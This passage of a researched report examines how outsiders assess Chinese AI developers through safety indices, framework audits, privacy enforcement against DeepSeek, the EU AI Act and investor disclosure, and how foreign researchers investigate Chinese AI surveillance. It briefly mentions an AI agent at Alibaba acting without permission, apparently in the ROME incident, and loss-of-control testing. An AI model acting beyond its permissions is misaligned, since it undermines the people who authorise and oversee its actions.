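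The Chinese companies did best on current harms, which depends heavily on benchmark tests of the models, and worst on subjects where reviewers had to rely on what companies disclose about their own conduct. One reviewer found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected, and the panel credited the company for its response when an agent acted without permission, probably in the ROME incident. Alibaba might have avoided some awkward questions if its researchers had kept quiet about ROME, so it is good that the reviewers did not simply mark the company down.

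Zhipu gained little from answering the survey. Its overall score is almost the same as Alibaba's, and its grade fell from D in the previous edition to D-. DeepSeek's grade fell from D to F. After four editions, there is no sign yet that the index has led a Chinese company to publish a framework.

The institute's own opinions also affect the grades a little. Under information sharing, reviewers see whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A company could have excellent safety tests and still oppose a ban. But this is one heading out of 37, and removing it would not raise DeepSeek's F for risk assessment.

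### Stanford's transparency scores

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) grades only how much companies disclose about their models and business. Its *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and included Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the methods paper, added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. The index doesn't measure safety, because a company can score well by disclosing a careless practice.

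The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the team made the indicators more demanding. Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta scored 31 and Mistral 18, and that all four newcomers were in the bottom half. A post on the programmers' site DEV Community, *Do know about the AI transparency index*, gives DeepSeek's score as 32 and Alibaba's as 26, compared with 95 for IBM. DeepSeek therefore scored slightly higher than Meta, although the Future of Life Institute placed it far behind. Stanford assessed DeepSeek on R1, whose weights are public, so publishing a model's weights is not enough for a high score.

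Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and neither submitted a report on itself. Seven other companies did. The Stanford team wrote the reports on Alibaba, DeepSeek and four non-Chinese companies that also didn't submit one, Anthropic, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI. This may have lowered some of the six companies' scores, because the researchers could only credit information they found.

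### Concordia AI's monitoring

Concordia AI tests models itself, so it does not need their developers to answer a questionnaire. Its monitoring platform, launched in November 2025, tracks models from leading Chinese, American and European companies in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. For each area, it combines a score for what a model can do with a score for how well its safeguards work. For biological risks, the most worrying model is one that knows a lot about pathogens and seldom refuses to share that knowledge. A model with mediocre safeguards may still be more dangerous than one with none if it is more capable.

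This avoids some of the problems with grading documents. A company cannot raise its score by publishing an elegant policy, and is not at a disadvantage if it publishes nothing in English. But Concordia, like the foreign testers, sees only the finished model. Its scores are also hard to translate into real danger, because a doubled risk score does not mean that an attack is twice as likely.

Concordia matters mostly because it is based in Beijing. It can talk to Chinese developers and officials in their own language, and they can't dismiss its findings as easily as a report from the US Department of Commerce. It has also helped to write the most detailed framework that a Chinese company could adopt. But it has to stay on reasonable terms with the people it assesses. It can report that a Chinese model has a high risk score, and it has published comparisons that include Chinese models. A public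 campaign to make Alibaba withdraw a model would be much riskier, for the reasons that apply to any campaign group in China.

### Would a published framework help?

If DeepSeek or Zhipu published a safety framework, outsiders could grade it, as they have graded those of companies outside China. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 such frameworks on 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

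One criterion was whether a company commits not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. All 12 companies scored 0%, which means only that their frameworks contain no such commitment. It does not show that any of them has suppressed a finding. But if OpenAI paid a laboratory to test its next model and the laboratory found something alarming, nothing in OpenAI's framework, as Stelling and colleagues read it, would stop the company from asking for gentler wording or delaying publication. A Chinese company that copied the best Western framework would also lack this commitment.

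The study graded the frameworks as written, so a company could score well and then ignore its own policy. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the document of test results it had promised in its framework. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped G42 write the framework that came third.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of the frameworks. About 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies' own accounts of the revisions failed to identify 64% of the important changes, or 30% if vague mentions are counted. The exact figures are uncertain because an AI model did the first round of coding and no other person coded the commitments independently.

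These are good reasons not to treat a framework as proof of safety. But Zhu could measure Western companies' backsliding only because those companies had published their earlier commitments. If Zhipu has privately lowered its standards since 2024, nobody outside the company can show it.

### Do the graders miss what regulators see?

Chinese companies can reasonably complain that the scorecards were designed for a different system. American companies have traditionally made voluntary promises and advertised them, whereas Chinese companies deal with officials. For example, China has required companies to label AI-generated content since September 2025. A Chinese company that complies may not write a policy about it, while an American company that labels images voluntarily will probably announce it in a blog post. The CAC may have extensive records on a model that looks undocumented to a researcher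 abroad. Foreign graders may also miss notices posted only in Chinese on WeChat, such as ByteDance's recruitment notice.

The Future of Life Institute took this objection seriously, giving its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese laws, standards and drafts for each subject. It also acknowledged that the shortage of voluntary commitments may partly reflect what Chinese regulators expect. One of the seven reviewers was Yi Zeng, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing. If anything, Chinese regulation seems to have helped the companies' ratings, which according to the index largely reflect the rules they work under rather than their own leadership.

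The objection is also weakest for frontier risks, where the companies did worst. According to the institute, when it gathered its evidence, no national regulation or standard in China explicitly covered these risks or set out how to assess them. Shenzhen requires assessments of high-risk AI, but its rules do not apply to Zhipu in Beijing or to DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou. A draft standard in Shanghai mentions biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but calls for detailed tests only of cyber risks. The national AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends that developers test for loss of control, but it is guidance with no penalties. So a company that reported nothing about biological weapons was probably not leaving out a test that the law required. Officials may have asked for one informally, but there is no public evidence that they did.

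An outsider still can't tell a careful, secretive company from a careless one. The institute acknowledges this and says it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. DeepSeek's F is therefore good evidence that the company discloses very little, but much weaker evidence about what its engineers do. A bank that wants to use V4, or a foreign government unsure whether to worry about it, has to decide anyway, and it would be foolish to assume that DeepSeek ran tests it hasn't disclosed and that they went well.

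Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public disclosure can never be enough, because some of the most important details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret them. They propose that independent auditors examine a company's models, training records and decisions, interview its staff, and publish their conclusions without revealing the secrets, much as accountants do when they audit a company's books. Western companies are still far from this. The Future of Life Institute found that almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers.

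An auditor in China would also have to judge what it could safely publish, because the laws on state secrets and espionage are vague. ByteDance has promised to work with outside testers, and how it does so will show how much scrutiny a company can allow. If the documents for its next major model name the testers, describe what they were allowed to see and include a finding that embarrasses ByteDance, they would disclose more than DeepSeek or Zhipu did about their flagship models.

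## Foreign regulators and stock-exchange disclosure

A Chinese company such as ByteDance can decide how much to show an outside tester. It has less choice once it offers a chatbot to Koreans or sells shares in Hong Kong, because it then falls under rules that the Chinese government did not write. In early 2025, privacy regulators began questioning DeepSeek after the release of R1 made its app popular around the world within days.

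### Italy's order

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek which personal data the chatbot collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether the company kept the data on servers in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that European law did not apply to it.

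The Garante checked and found that the app had indeed gone, but the website still worked and registered users could log in, according to its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied to DeepSeek because it covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the Union. The authority found that the company had failed to cooperate, had no representative in the EU, and stored data in China without the required safeguards. Its privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of the data. The Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately or face fines and criminal penalties.

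The Garante learned almost nothing from DeepSeek itself. It based its findings on the company's published privacy policy and a visit to the website. A journalist could have used the same sources but could not have issued an order based on the findings.

In *DeepSeek One Year Later*, Christakis and Raj (2026) trace what the company changed. By 14 February 2025 its privacy policy had a section for European users. The December 2025 version gives a legal basis for each purpose, lists users' rights and says openly that the data goes to China. In late May DeepSeek appointed the Viennese firm Prighter as its EU representative. Pulse-Z's *Too much data, too little protection* attributes this to pressure from the Greek authority, which had opened an investigation a week after the campaign group Homo Digitalis asked for one. Consumer organisations in Belgium, Portugal and Spain also filed complaints,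 so independent groups of the kind that China restricts helped start some of these cases.

Italy's ban on DeepSeek was still in force in late January 2026. However, the country's competition authority, which had investigated whether DeepSeek failed to warn users that its chatbot may produce false information, closed its case in return for binding commitments, according to Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026).

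### South Korea's investigation

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found out much more. DeepSeek had launched there on 15 January 2025 without a local representative, so the commission had to send its questions by email. On 15 February, at the commission's request, the company withdrew the app from Korean stores, but people who already had it could keep using it.

The commission published its findings on 24 April. DeepSeek had sent the full text of what users typed, along with information about their devices, networks and apps, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. At least three companies in China and one in the United States received data, according to CADE Project's *Privacy violations*. Korea's Personal Information Protection Act required DeepSeek to ask for consent and to mention the transfers in its privacy policy, but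 it had done neither.

According to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), DeepSeek explained that it used Volcano's cloud services to improve security and the user experience, and said that Volcano operated separately from ByteDance. The commission replied that there was no need to send the prompts. DeepSeek had stopped sending them on 10 April, two weeks before the findings came out.

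An outsider with the right software could have noticed that the app was contacting ByteDance's servers. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) mentions that DeepSeek also gave the commission documents about its transfers. Only the company could supply those. The investigation also cleared up a suspicion raised by the original privacy policy, which said that DeepSeek collected "keystroke patterns and rhythms" that can help to identify a person. The company told investigators that it had drafted the passage before deciding what to collect, and had never gathered such data.

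The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, establish a legal basis for transfers abroad, keep a full privacy policy in Korean and appoint a domestic representative. Downloads resumed on 28 April. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations in part, whereas Christakis and Raj write that it accepted them, giving them the force of binding orders and requiring the company to report on its compliance within 60 days. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

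DeepSeek went further in February 2026 by letting Korean users turn off training on their conversations in the settings. Previously, they had to send an email to opt out. According to ZDNet Korea's article on the new opt-out (2026), the revised policy also allows DeepSeek to transfer only prompts to China, and only after removing identifying details. The company may now keep data until it has finished training or improving a model, instead of until the user closes the account. ZDNet Korea expects this to mean faster deletion, but DeepSeek could also keep data longer if training continues after an account is closed.

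On 9 September 2026 the commission told five companies to improve how they handle requests about personal data, according to NewsTomato's report on the follow-up inspection (2026). DeepSeek had answered Korean users in Chinese, Tesla's Korean subsidiary had answered in English, and the Korean AI company Wrtn had not answered at all. The other two companies were OpenAI and Nike.

This is the closest any authority has come to an outside check on a Chinese frontier developer. The commission obtained facts from inside the company, published them, and got DeepSeek to change its service. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference from Europe partly to the commission's record of tough enforcement, which made its threats credible, and partly to DeepSeek's interest in the market. They call this "selective engagement", but allow that a small firm facing a dozen regulators may have had to choose whom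 to answer first.

### Berlin and the app stores

Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, tried to act against DeepSeek through other companies. On 6 May 2025 she gave DeepSeek three options: remove its apps from German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it. The EU has not recognised China's privacy protection as adequate, so Article 46(1) allows transfers there only if the company provides suitable safeguards and people keep enforceable rights. DeepSeek could not convince Kamp that German users' data was safe from the Chinese authorities, and it took none of the three options.

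Kamp could have fined DeepSeek but chose not to because she could not have collected the money in China, as Matussek (2025) reported in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*. On 27 June she instead reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The two companies then had to review the notice and decide whether to block the app, according to her office's press release, *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (BlnBDI, 2025).

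Both declined. In her annual report, BlnBDI's *Jahresbericht 2025*, Kamp announces that she will use the complaint procedure in Article 20 of the Act and could follow it with out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21. Christakis and Raj found that the app was still available in both German stores in January 2026.

Kamp's legal argument may be flawed. Christakis and Raj point out that, under the guidelines of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, a foreign company that collects data directly from Europeans is not making a "transfer" in the GDPR's sense. Article 46 would then not apply, though DeepSeek would still have to meet the rules on security, transparency and legal basis, which Italy relied on. Her argument looks stronger for data that DeepSeek passes on to separate Chinese processors, because one company then gives the data to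 another.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* raises a different objection, that Berlin's method makes Apple and Google the judges of complicated privacy disputes. The two companies also have commercial reasons to keep popular apps, and one country might treat an app as illegal while its neighbour does not.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The privacy regulators asked what DeepSeek did with people's data, but not whether its models could help someone build a weapon. The EU's AI Act covers that danger and applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based and even if the model is free.

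Since August 2025 such a company has had to document its model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If it is outside the EU, it must appoint a representative there who can answer the authorities. Developers of open models need only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model poses "systemic risk". A developer whose model poses such a risk must meet all these requirements and also test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

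The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token (N) and by the number of tokens in its training data (D). DeepSeek reported 37 billion and 14.8 trillion for V3, the model on which it built R1, so

C ≈ 6ND = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

That is about a third of the threshold. A company can therefore build a model that alarms governments and still have to produce little more than two documents under EU rules, though the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Newer and larger Chinese models may exceed it. Some may also lose the exemption for open models if their licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

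The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to give the Commission a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, which is more than DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba has published. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories in August 2025, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. DeepSeek has a representative in Vienna, but it made the appointment under the GDPR, and the AI Act requires a separate mandate. The Commission does not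 have to announce its requests for information, so a Chinese company could receive one without the public knowing.

The Act could produce evidence that foreign testers lack, since the Commission may ask what a developer's own tests found. But a company without offices or assets in Europe can ignore the request, which is the same problem Kamp had.

### What investors can read

Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which required each to publish a prospectus with enough information for investors to judge its finances and prospects. The accounts show what building models costs. Zhipu lost roughly 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of a little over 300 million, and MiniMax lost about $465 million on revenue of about $30 million. A company in that position has a strong incentive to release its next model quickly, which is relevant when judging its claims to put safety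 first.

A company must also tell investors about serious legal trouble. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California, alleging that its video generator, Hailuo, copied their characters. The US Commerce Department had put Zhipu on its export blacklist in January 2025. MiniMax had to disclose the lawsuit and Zhipu had to disclose the blacklisting, because either could cost shareholders money.

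Anyone who authorises the issue of an untrue prospectus in Hong Kong risks up to three years in prison, and investors can claim compensation. In 2012 a court made Hontex, a fabric maker from Fujian that had overstated its revenue, offer about HK$1 billion to buy back its shares. The regulator did not have to chase the company on the mainland because it had already frozen most of the money Hontex had raised, whereas Kamp had nothing similar to freeze.

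But securities law protects people who buy shares, not people whom a model might harm. Zhipu could be liable if it falsely told investors that it had tested whether a model would help with chemical weapons, but usually not if it said nothing, because no listing rule requires such tests. If an accident led a regulator to shut down Zhipu's chatbot, the company would have to announce the shutdown promptly because the news would affect the share price, but the announcement would come after the harm had happened.

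Few close readers of a prospectus look for dangers to the public. The banks and auditors who check it before publication work for the company. The exchange and the securities regulator look for missing or misleading information, and analysts mostly want to forecast profits. Short sellers, who bet that a share will fall, have the best reason to dig for bad news, but they risk punishment in Hong Kong. In 2012 the American short seller Andrew Left published a report claiming that Evergrande, a property developer that defaulted in 2021, was insolvent. In 2016 a Hong Kong tribunal found the report false or misleading and banned him from the city's markets for five years.

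Mainland law also applies to mainland companies that list in Hong Kong. They must register their listing plans with China's securities regulator, and under 2023 rules they need official approval before giving state secrets to foreign banks, auditors or regulators. A developer can also do without outside investors. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 with a hedge fund's money and never had to write a prospectus.

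### The limits of foreign pressure

A foreign regulator's main threat is to close its market, which works only on companies that want to operate there. The Garante had already banned ChatGPT in March 2023 over similar failings. It lifted the ban within weeks, after OpenAI improved its privacy notices and let people keep their data out of training. DeepSeek told the Garante that it had never meant to enter Italy. Once DeepSeek has given up its Italian users, the Garante has little leverage over it.

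An office in Europe makes it easier for regulators there to act against a company, but not always quickly. TikTok, ByteDance's video app, has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish regulator could rule directly against its transfers of data to China. TikTok challenged the ruling in court. BlnBDI's *TikTok muss Nutzer:innen über Datenübermittlungen nach China informieren* (2025) reports that the transfers were continuing that December, and that for the time being TikTok only had to tell its users about them.

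DeepSeek could also grow elsewhere. Christakis and Raj report that its downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after R1 appeared, and they cite Microsoft estimates that it has 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia. They think regulation has kept its share low in the West. The effect of regulation is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT's head start, but the Korean figures give their view some support. DeepSeek had more than 1.2 million weekly users in South Korea in February 2025 and fewer than 60,000 monthly users in January 2026, nine months after the app returned. The company lost most of its users there even though it had cooperated with the commission, so its example is unlikely to encourage other companies to cooperate.

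Rivalry between governments makes foreign regulators' motives harder to judge. In April 2025 the Trump administration was considering whether to stop DeepSeek from buying American technology and Americans from using its service. Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic banned DeepSeek from government systems on security grounds. Christakis and Raj note that European action against DeepSeek removes a competitor to American companies. Chinese officials can therefore present almost any foreign finding as protectionism. That charge is least convincing where an authority has treated other countries' companies in the same way, as Italy did with OpenAI and Korea did with Tesla and Nike. India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

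Even a ban that works perfectly stops only the service, so a company in Milan can still run R1 on its own computers. Doing so would meet the Garante's objection to storing Italians' data in China, but the model would be just as easy to jailbreak.

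## Researchers abroad who investigate AI surveillance

Foreign regulators can question DeepSeek because it offers a chatbot to people in their countries. They have no such power over the Chinese police, who use AI to recognise faces, track phones and pick out suspects. People in China can rarely challenge the police in court or in the press, and much of what the public knows about these systems comes from human rights groups, universities and specialist publications abroad. These researchers cannot inspect police systems in places such as Xinjiang, so they work from apps, tenders, blocked messages and stolen files.

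### Taking apart a police app

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. By credible estimates, the authorities there held up to a million people in political education camps in the late 2010s. The police used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide whom to investigate. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch, a campaign group based in New York, obtained a copy of the phone app that connected officials to the platform.

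Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019, explains how the group studied a police surveillance app. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered the app, taking it apart to see what data and instructions it contained. The forms and menus were stored in the app itself, so the researchers could recreate many of the screens without connecting to the police's computers. The forms had fields for details as small as a person's height to the centimetre and the colour of their car. The app treated 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious, along with behaviour such as often avoiding the front door. When the platform flagged someone, an officer received an instruction through the app to investigate. The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks.

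Human Rights Watch showed the screenshots to a person who knew the app, and he recognised it. Records also linked the app to the platform. The app's developer belonged to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, and procurement notices named another CETC subsidiary as the platform's supplier. The researchers had no password, so they could read the questions that officials asked but not the answers. In November 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published files that provided some of the missing information. According to the files, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent more than 15,000 of them to the camps.

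Human Rights Watch also mistakenly linked the app to face-recognition software from Megvii, one of China's largest companies in the field. It later published a correction because the Megvii code in the app did not work.

CETC and the developer did not answer the group's letter. The group had asked foreign governments to sanction Chen Quanguo, Xinjiang's Party secretary, and the United States did so in July 2020. By then the US government also had satellite pictures, survivors' testimony and leaked documents, so evidence from the app probably contributed only a little to the decision. There is no public evidence that the police stopped using the platform.

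### Tenders and a confidential test report

Chinese police forces buy much of their technology through public tenders, which must specify what the product has to do. A bureau that wants cameras to pick out Uyghurs may list that as a requirement. Healy (2021), a researcher at the American publication IPVM, told an unofficial tribunal in London that tenders requiring Uyghur face detection were commonplace. IPVM covers the video surveillance trade, and for most of its history only people in that business read it, according to The Atlantic's *The Tech Site That Took On China's Surveillance State* (2023). Its reporters can read technical specifications, and large newspapers began to work with them.

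IPVM made its best-known discovery through a Google search. *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes a report on Huawei's European website that was marked confidential and dated 8 January 2018. Huawei had tested Megvii's face-recognition software on Huawei servers and cameras. The report listed dozens of basic functions that Huawei had verified, including a "Uyghur alert", which Megvii's software passed.

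The document was on Huawei's site, and Huawei deleted it soon after IPVM asked about it. Neither company denied that it was genuine, according to The Standard's *Huawei and Megvii tested software to alert police to Uighurs report says*. Huawei said it was only a test with no real-world application. Megvii said it did not design its products to target ethnic groups, and China's Foreign Ministry called the story slander. The test report does not mention where anyone used the software. It is good evidence that the two companies had a working version, and the tenders are good evidence that police wanted to buy such software. Neither can show that an alert led to a particular arrest.

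Within days, the French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended his sponsorship deal with Huawei, and the head of communications at Huawei Denmark resigned. Huawei promised to investigate but does not appear to have published a result. The United States had already put Megvii on its export blacklist in October 2019, before IPVM's discovery. IPVM also checked the prospectus for Megvii's failed stock-market listing, which named an executive at the French company Schneider Electric as a member of Megvii's AI ethics committee. He told IPVM that he had declined the invitation.

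Job advertisements can be useful in the same way. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* cites a count of more than 1.7 million censorship-related job ads from Chinese companies, including shopping malls, between 2015 and 2022.

### Measuring censorship from outside

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studies censorship by experiment. In *We Chat, They Watch* (2020), it investigated whether WeChat monitors people outside China. WeChat censors accounts registered with a mainland Chinese phone number. To block a forbidden image or document quickly, it compares the file's hash, a short code computed from the contents, with the hashes of files it has already banned. Even a slight alteration changes the hash, so WeChat has to examine the altered file again.

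The researchers altered some forbidden files and sent them to a Chinese account. The first copy of each got through because WeChat had not yet examined it. The researchers then altered the files again and passed them between two foreign accounts before sending them to the Chinese one. This time WeChat blocked them immediately, so it must have examined the files while the foreign accounts were exchanging them, and used what it found to censor users in China.

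Anyone with the right accounts can repeat an experiment like this, so nobody has to authenticate a document. WeChat's owner, Tencent, replied that content shared among international users is private, and it announced no change. Law (2026) recounts a simpler test in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, which WeChat users ran in September 2025 after a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing immortality. One user sent a colleague a joke about the conversation. The message stayed on his desktop screen but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

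Citizen Lab has had more success getting companies to fix security flaws. In 2024 it reported that eavesdroppers could read what people typed on keyboard apps from eight companies, including Baidu and Xiaomi, and most of the companies fixed the worst flaws. A company can fix such flaws without upsetting officials, but Tencent would break Chinese law if it stopped censoring.

### Leaked files and open servers

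On 11 September 2025 a group of hacktivists published more than 500 gigabytes of files from Geedge Networks, a company that sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering the internet. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* calls it the largest leak of internal documents in the firewall's history. The files, which include source code, work logs and staff messages, concern both Geedge and a partner laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Geedge's clients included governments in Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian, and it exported its products to Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Myanmar and Pakistan.

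Journalists and several organisations, including Amnesty International and the Tor Project, had already spent almost a year reading 100,000 of the documents, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). Forging that much consistent material would be very hard. Researchers can also check the files, which contain nearly seven million internet domains, because anyone with a connection in Pakistan can see whether a listed site is blocked there. Law summarises what InterSecLab, one of the groups, found about AI: Geedge's software flags users and traffic that look suspicious, then human analysts review the alerts and adjust the software's sensitivity.

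A team at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee later found more ambitious plans in the same files. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes a system that combines people's internet traffic with their location. According to Business Standard's *China developing AI tool to predict who could pose political risk*, Geedge's researchers were trying in early 2024 to build behavioural profiles and use AI to identify people who might become a political risk. They were short of advanced chips and had to use older, weaker models. NDTV Profit's *China Explores AI To Predict Potential Dissenters, Leaked Documents Show* reports that there is no evidence Geedge has used the predictive system. Geedge has apparently not responded publicly to the findings, and no cancelled contract or sanction is known to have followed.

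The Australian broadcaster ABC obtained leaked files on social media censorship in 2025. According to RNZ (2025), which republished the story, AI systems scan every post before any human moderator sees it and are especially sensitive to references to the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. One file was a 2022 training manual for censors at Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. DeepSeek's chatbot refused to discuss the subject when ABC raised it, which is consistent with the files but does not prove them genuine. Law gives a reason the platforms still need people. Citizens who fear punishment keep quiet or invent code words, so the software has few examples of open dissent to learn from. The disclosures do not seem to have changed how the platforms work.

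Researchers can sometimes investigate surveillance systems without a leak. Early in 2026 Marc Hofer, a security researcher and journalist who writes as NetAskari, found an unprotected website that police in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing, had apparently commissioned to track foreigners. It held records on almost 12,000 people, including Hofer. His own record contained his passport number and a photograph taken by Chinese immigration officers, so he could authenticate the data more easily than most investigators could. The New York Times connected the site to a Beijing company that had applied for a patent on a nearly identical system, according to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency. Neither the company nor the police replied to the newspaper. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) notes that the site looked like a demonstration version, though it contained real people's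 data.

### How access has narrowed

In April 2023 CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic work, suspended foreign access to dissertations, statistical yearbooks and some other collections. Services that supply company records also restricted foreign users around that time, reportedly because American think tanks had been using Chinese sources to write about sensitive technology. None of them appears to have announced a return to full access. Many tenders are still online, but some government websites refuse connections from abroad, so researchers increasingly depend on archived copies and on colleagues inside China.

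Those colleagues have taken a greater risk since the revised Counter-Espionage Law, which is still in force, took effect in July 2023. Police had already raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. The last of them had left detention by March 2025, about two years later.

China has also sanctioned researchers by name. In March 2021 it banned the British academic Joanne Smith Finley and staff of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin from the country, in retaliation for Western sanctions over Xinjiang. Smith Finley had supplied a photograph of a checkpoint machine at a mosque in Urumqi that Human Rights Watch used in its study of the police app. China lifted similar measures against members of the European Parliament in April 2025 and serving British parliamentarians in January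 2026, but apparently not those against Smith Finley or MERICS. Universities can also yield to pressure without a formal sanction. Sheffield Hallam University in England halted Laura Murphy's research on Uyghur forced labour after security officers questioned one of its employees in China. It apologised and let her resume in October 2025.

Sources face the greatest risk. Human Rights Watch changed the names of the former Xinjiang residents it quoted and withheld where they came from. According to Human Rights in China, the Zhangjiakou website had recorded Sophia Yan, a former Telegraph correspondent, 78 times at a single road junction, which suggests how hard it has become to meet a source unobserved. Sources remain at risk after they move abroad. In November 2026 the campaign group Safeguard Defenders counted 1,247 liaison points in Chinese community organisations in at least 91 countries.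 It says the Party uses them to watch emigrants. The Tribune's *China expands global surveillance network with 1,247 overseas liaison points* takes the figure from The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Party. A liaison point may be only an office that helps with paperwork. Human Rights in China's October report describes digital espionage against Tibetans abroad. It also reports that Harbin Engineering University disciplined 20 students for using software to get past the Great Firewall and do research on foreign websites.

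Funding for this research has also shrunk. In early 2025 the Trump administration froze or cancelled grants that had paid for much of it, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which had mapped surveillance companies' business in Xinjiang, had to pause some of its research on China. The Open Technology Fund, which published the count of censorship job ads, went to court to keep its federal grant. Radio Free Asia stopped producing news in October 2025 and resumed some broadcasts to China in February 2026. Courts and Congress have restored part of the funding, but institutes can't easily rehire Uyghur-speaking analysts who have found other jobs.

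### The social credit score that never existed

Research from a distance can reach badly wrong conclusions, and the best-known example is social credit. Many people outside China wrongly believe that the government uses AI to give every citizen a single score, which falls if they jaywalk or criticise the Party and determines whether they may travel. In October 2018 Mike Pence, then the American vice-president, warned of an "Orwellian" system built around such a score.

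China has no national social credit score for individuals. The belief that it does seems to have come from merging several separate schemes. Courts blacklist people who can pay a judgment debt but refuse to, and bar them from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets. Alibaba's affiliate Ant runs a voluntary commercial rating called Sesame Credit that can spare customers a deposit. A few dozen towns have tried points schemes, most of which offer small rewards and have had little effect. The national policy, launched in 2014, deals mainly with companies that break regulations or fail to pay their debts, and relies much more on shared records and lists than on AI.

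The blacklists can still be unfair. Relatives of a debtor have suffered for his debts, and local officials have used lists to punish people who petition the government. Someone who objects to a score that doesn't exist will miss these problems.

Foreign researchers did much to correct the mistake, so it is a poor argument against studying China from abroad. Journalists and politicians had mostly repeated one another without reading the regulations. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School translated them, and Vincent Brussee explained for MERICS what they covered. Sanctions on MERICS and limits on access to Chinese databases make such corrections harder, so the Chinese government is partly responsible for the misunderstandings it complains about.

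### Does this work serve foreign governments?

Chinese officials also accuse foreign investigators of working for the US government, and some investigators do have close ties to it. General Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, heads Vanderbilt's Institute of National Security, which published the findings about Geedge's predictive system, according to Defense One (2025). The finding that Geedge lacked chips also suited supporters of American export controls, and former officials soon cited it as evidence that the controls worked.

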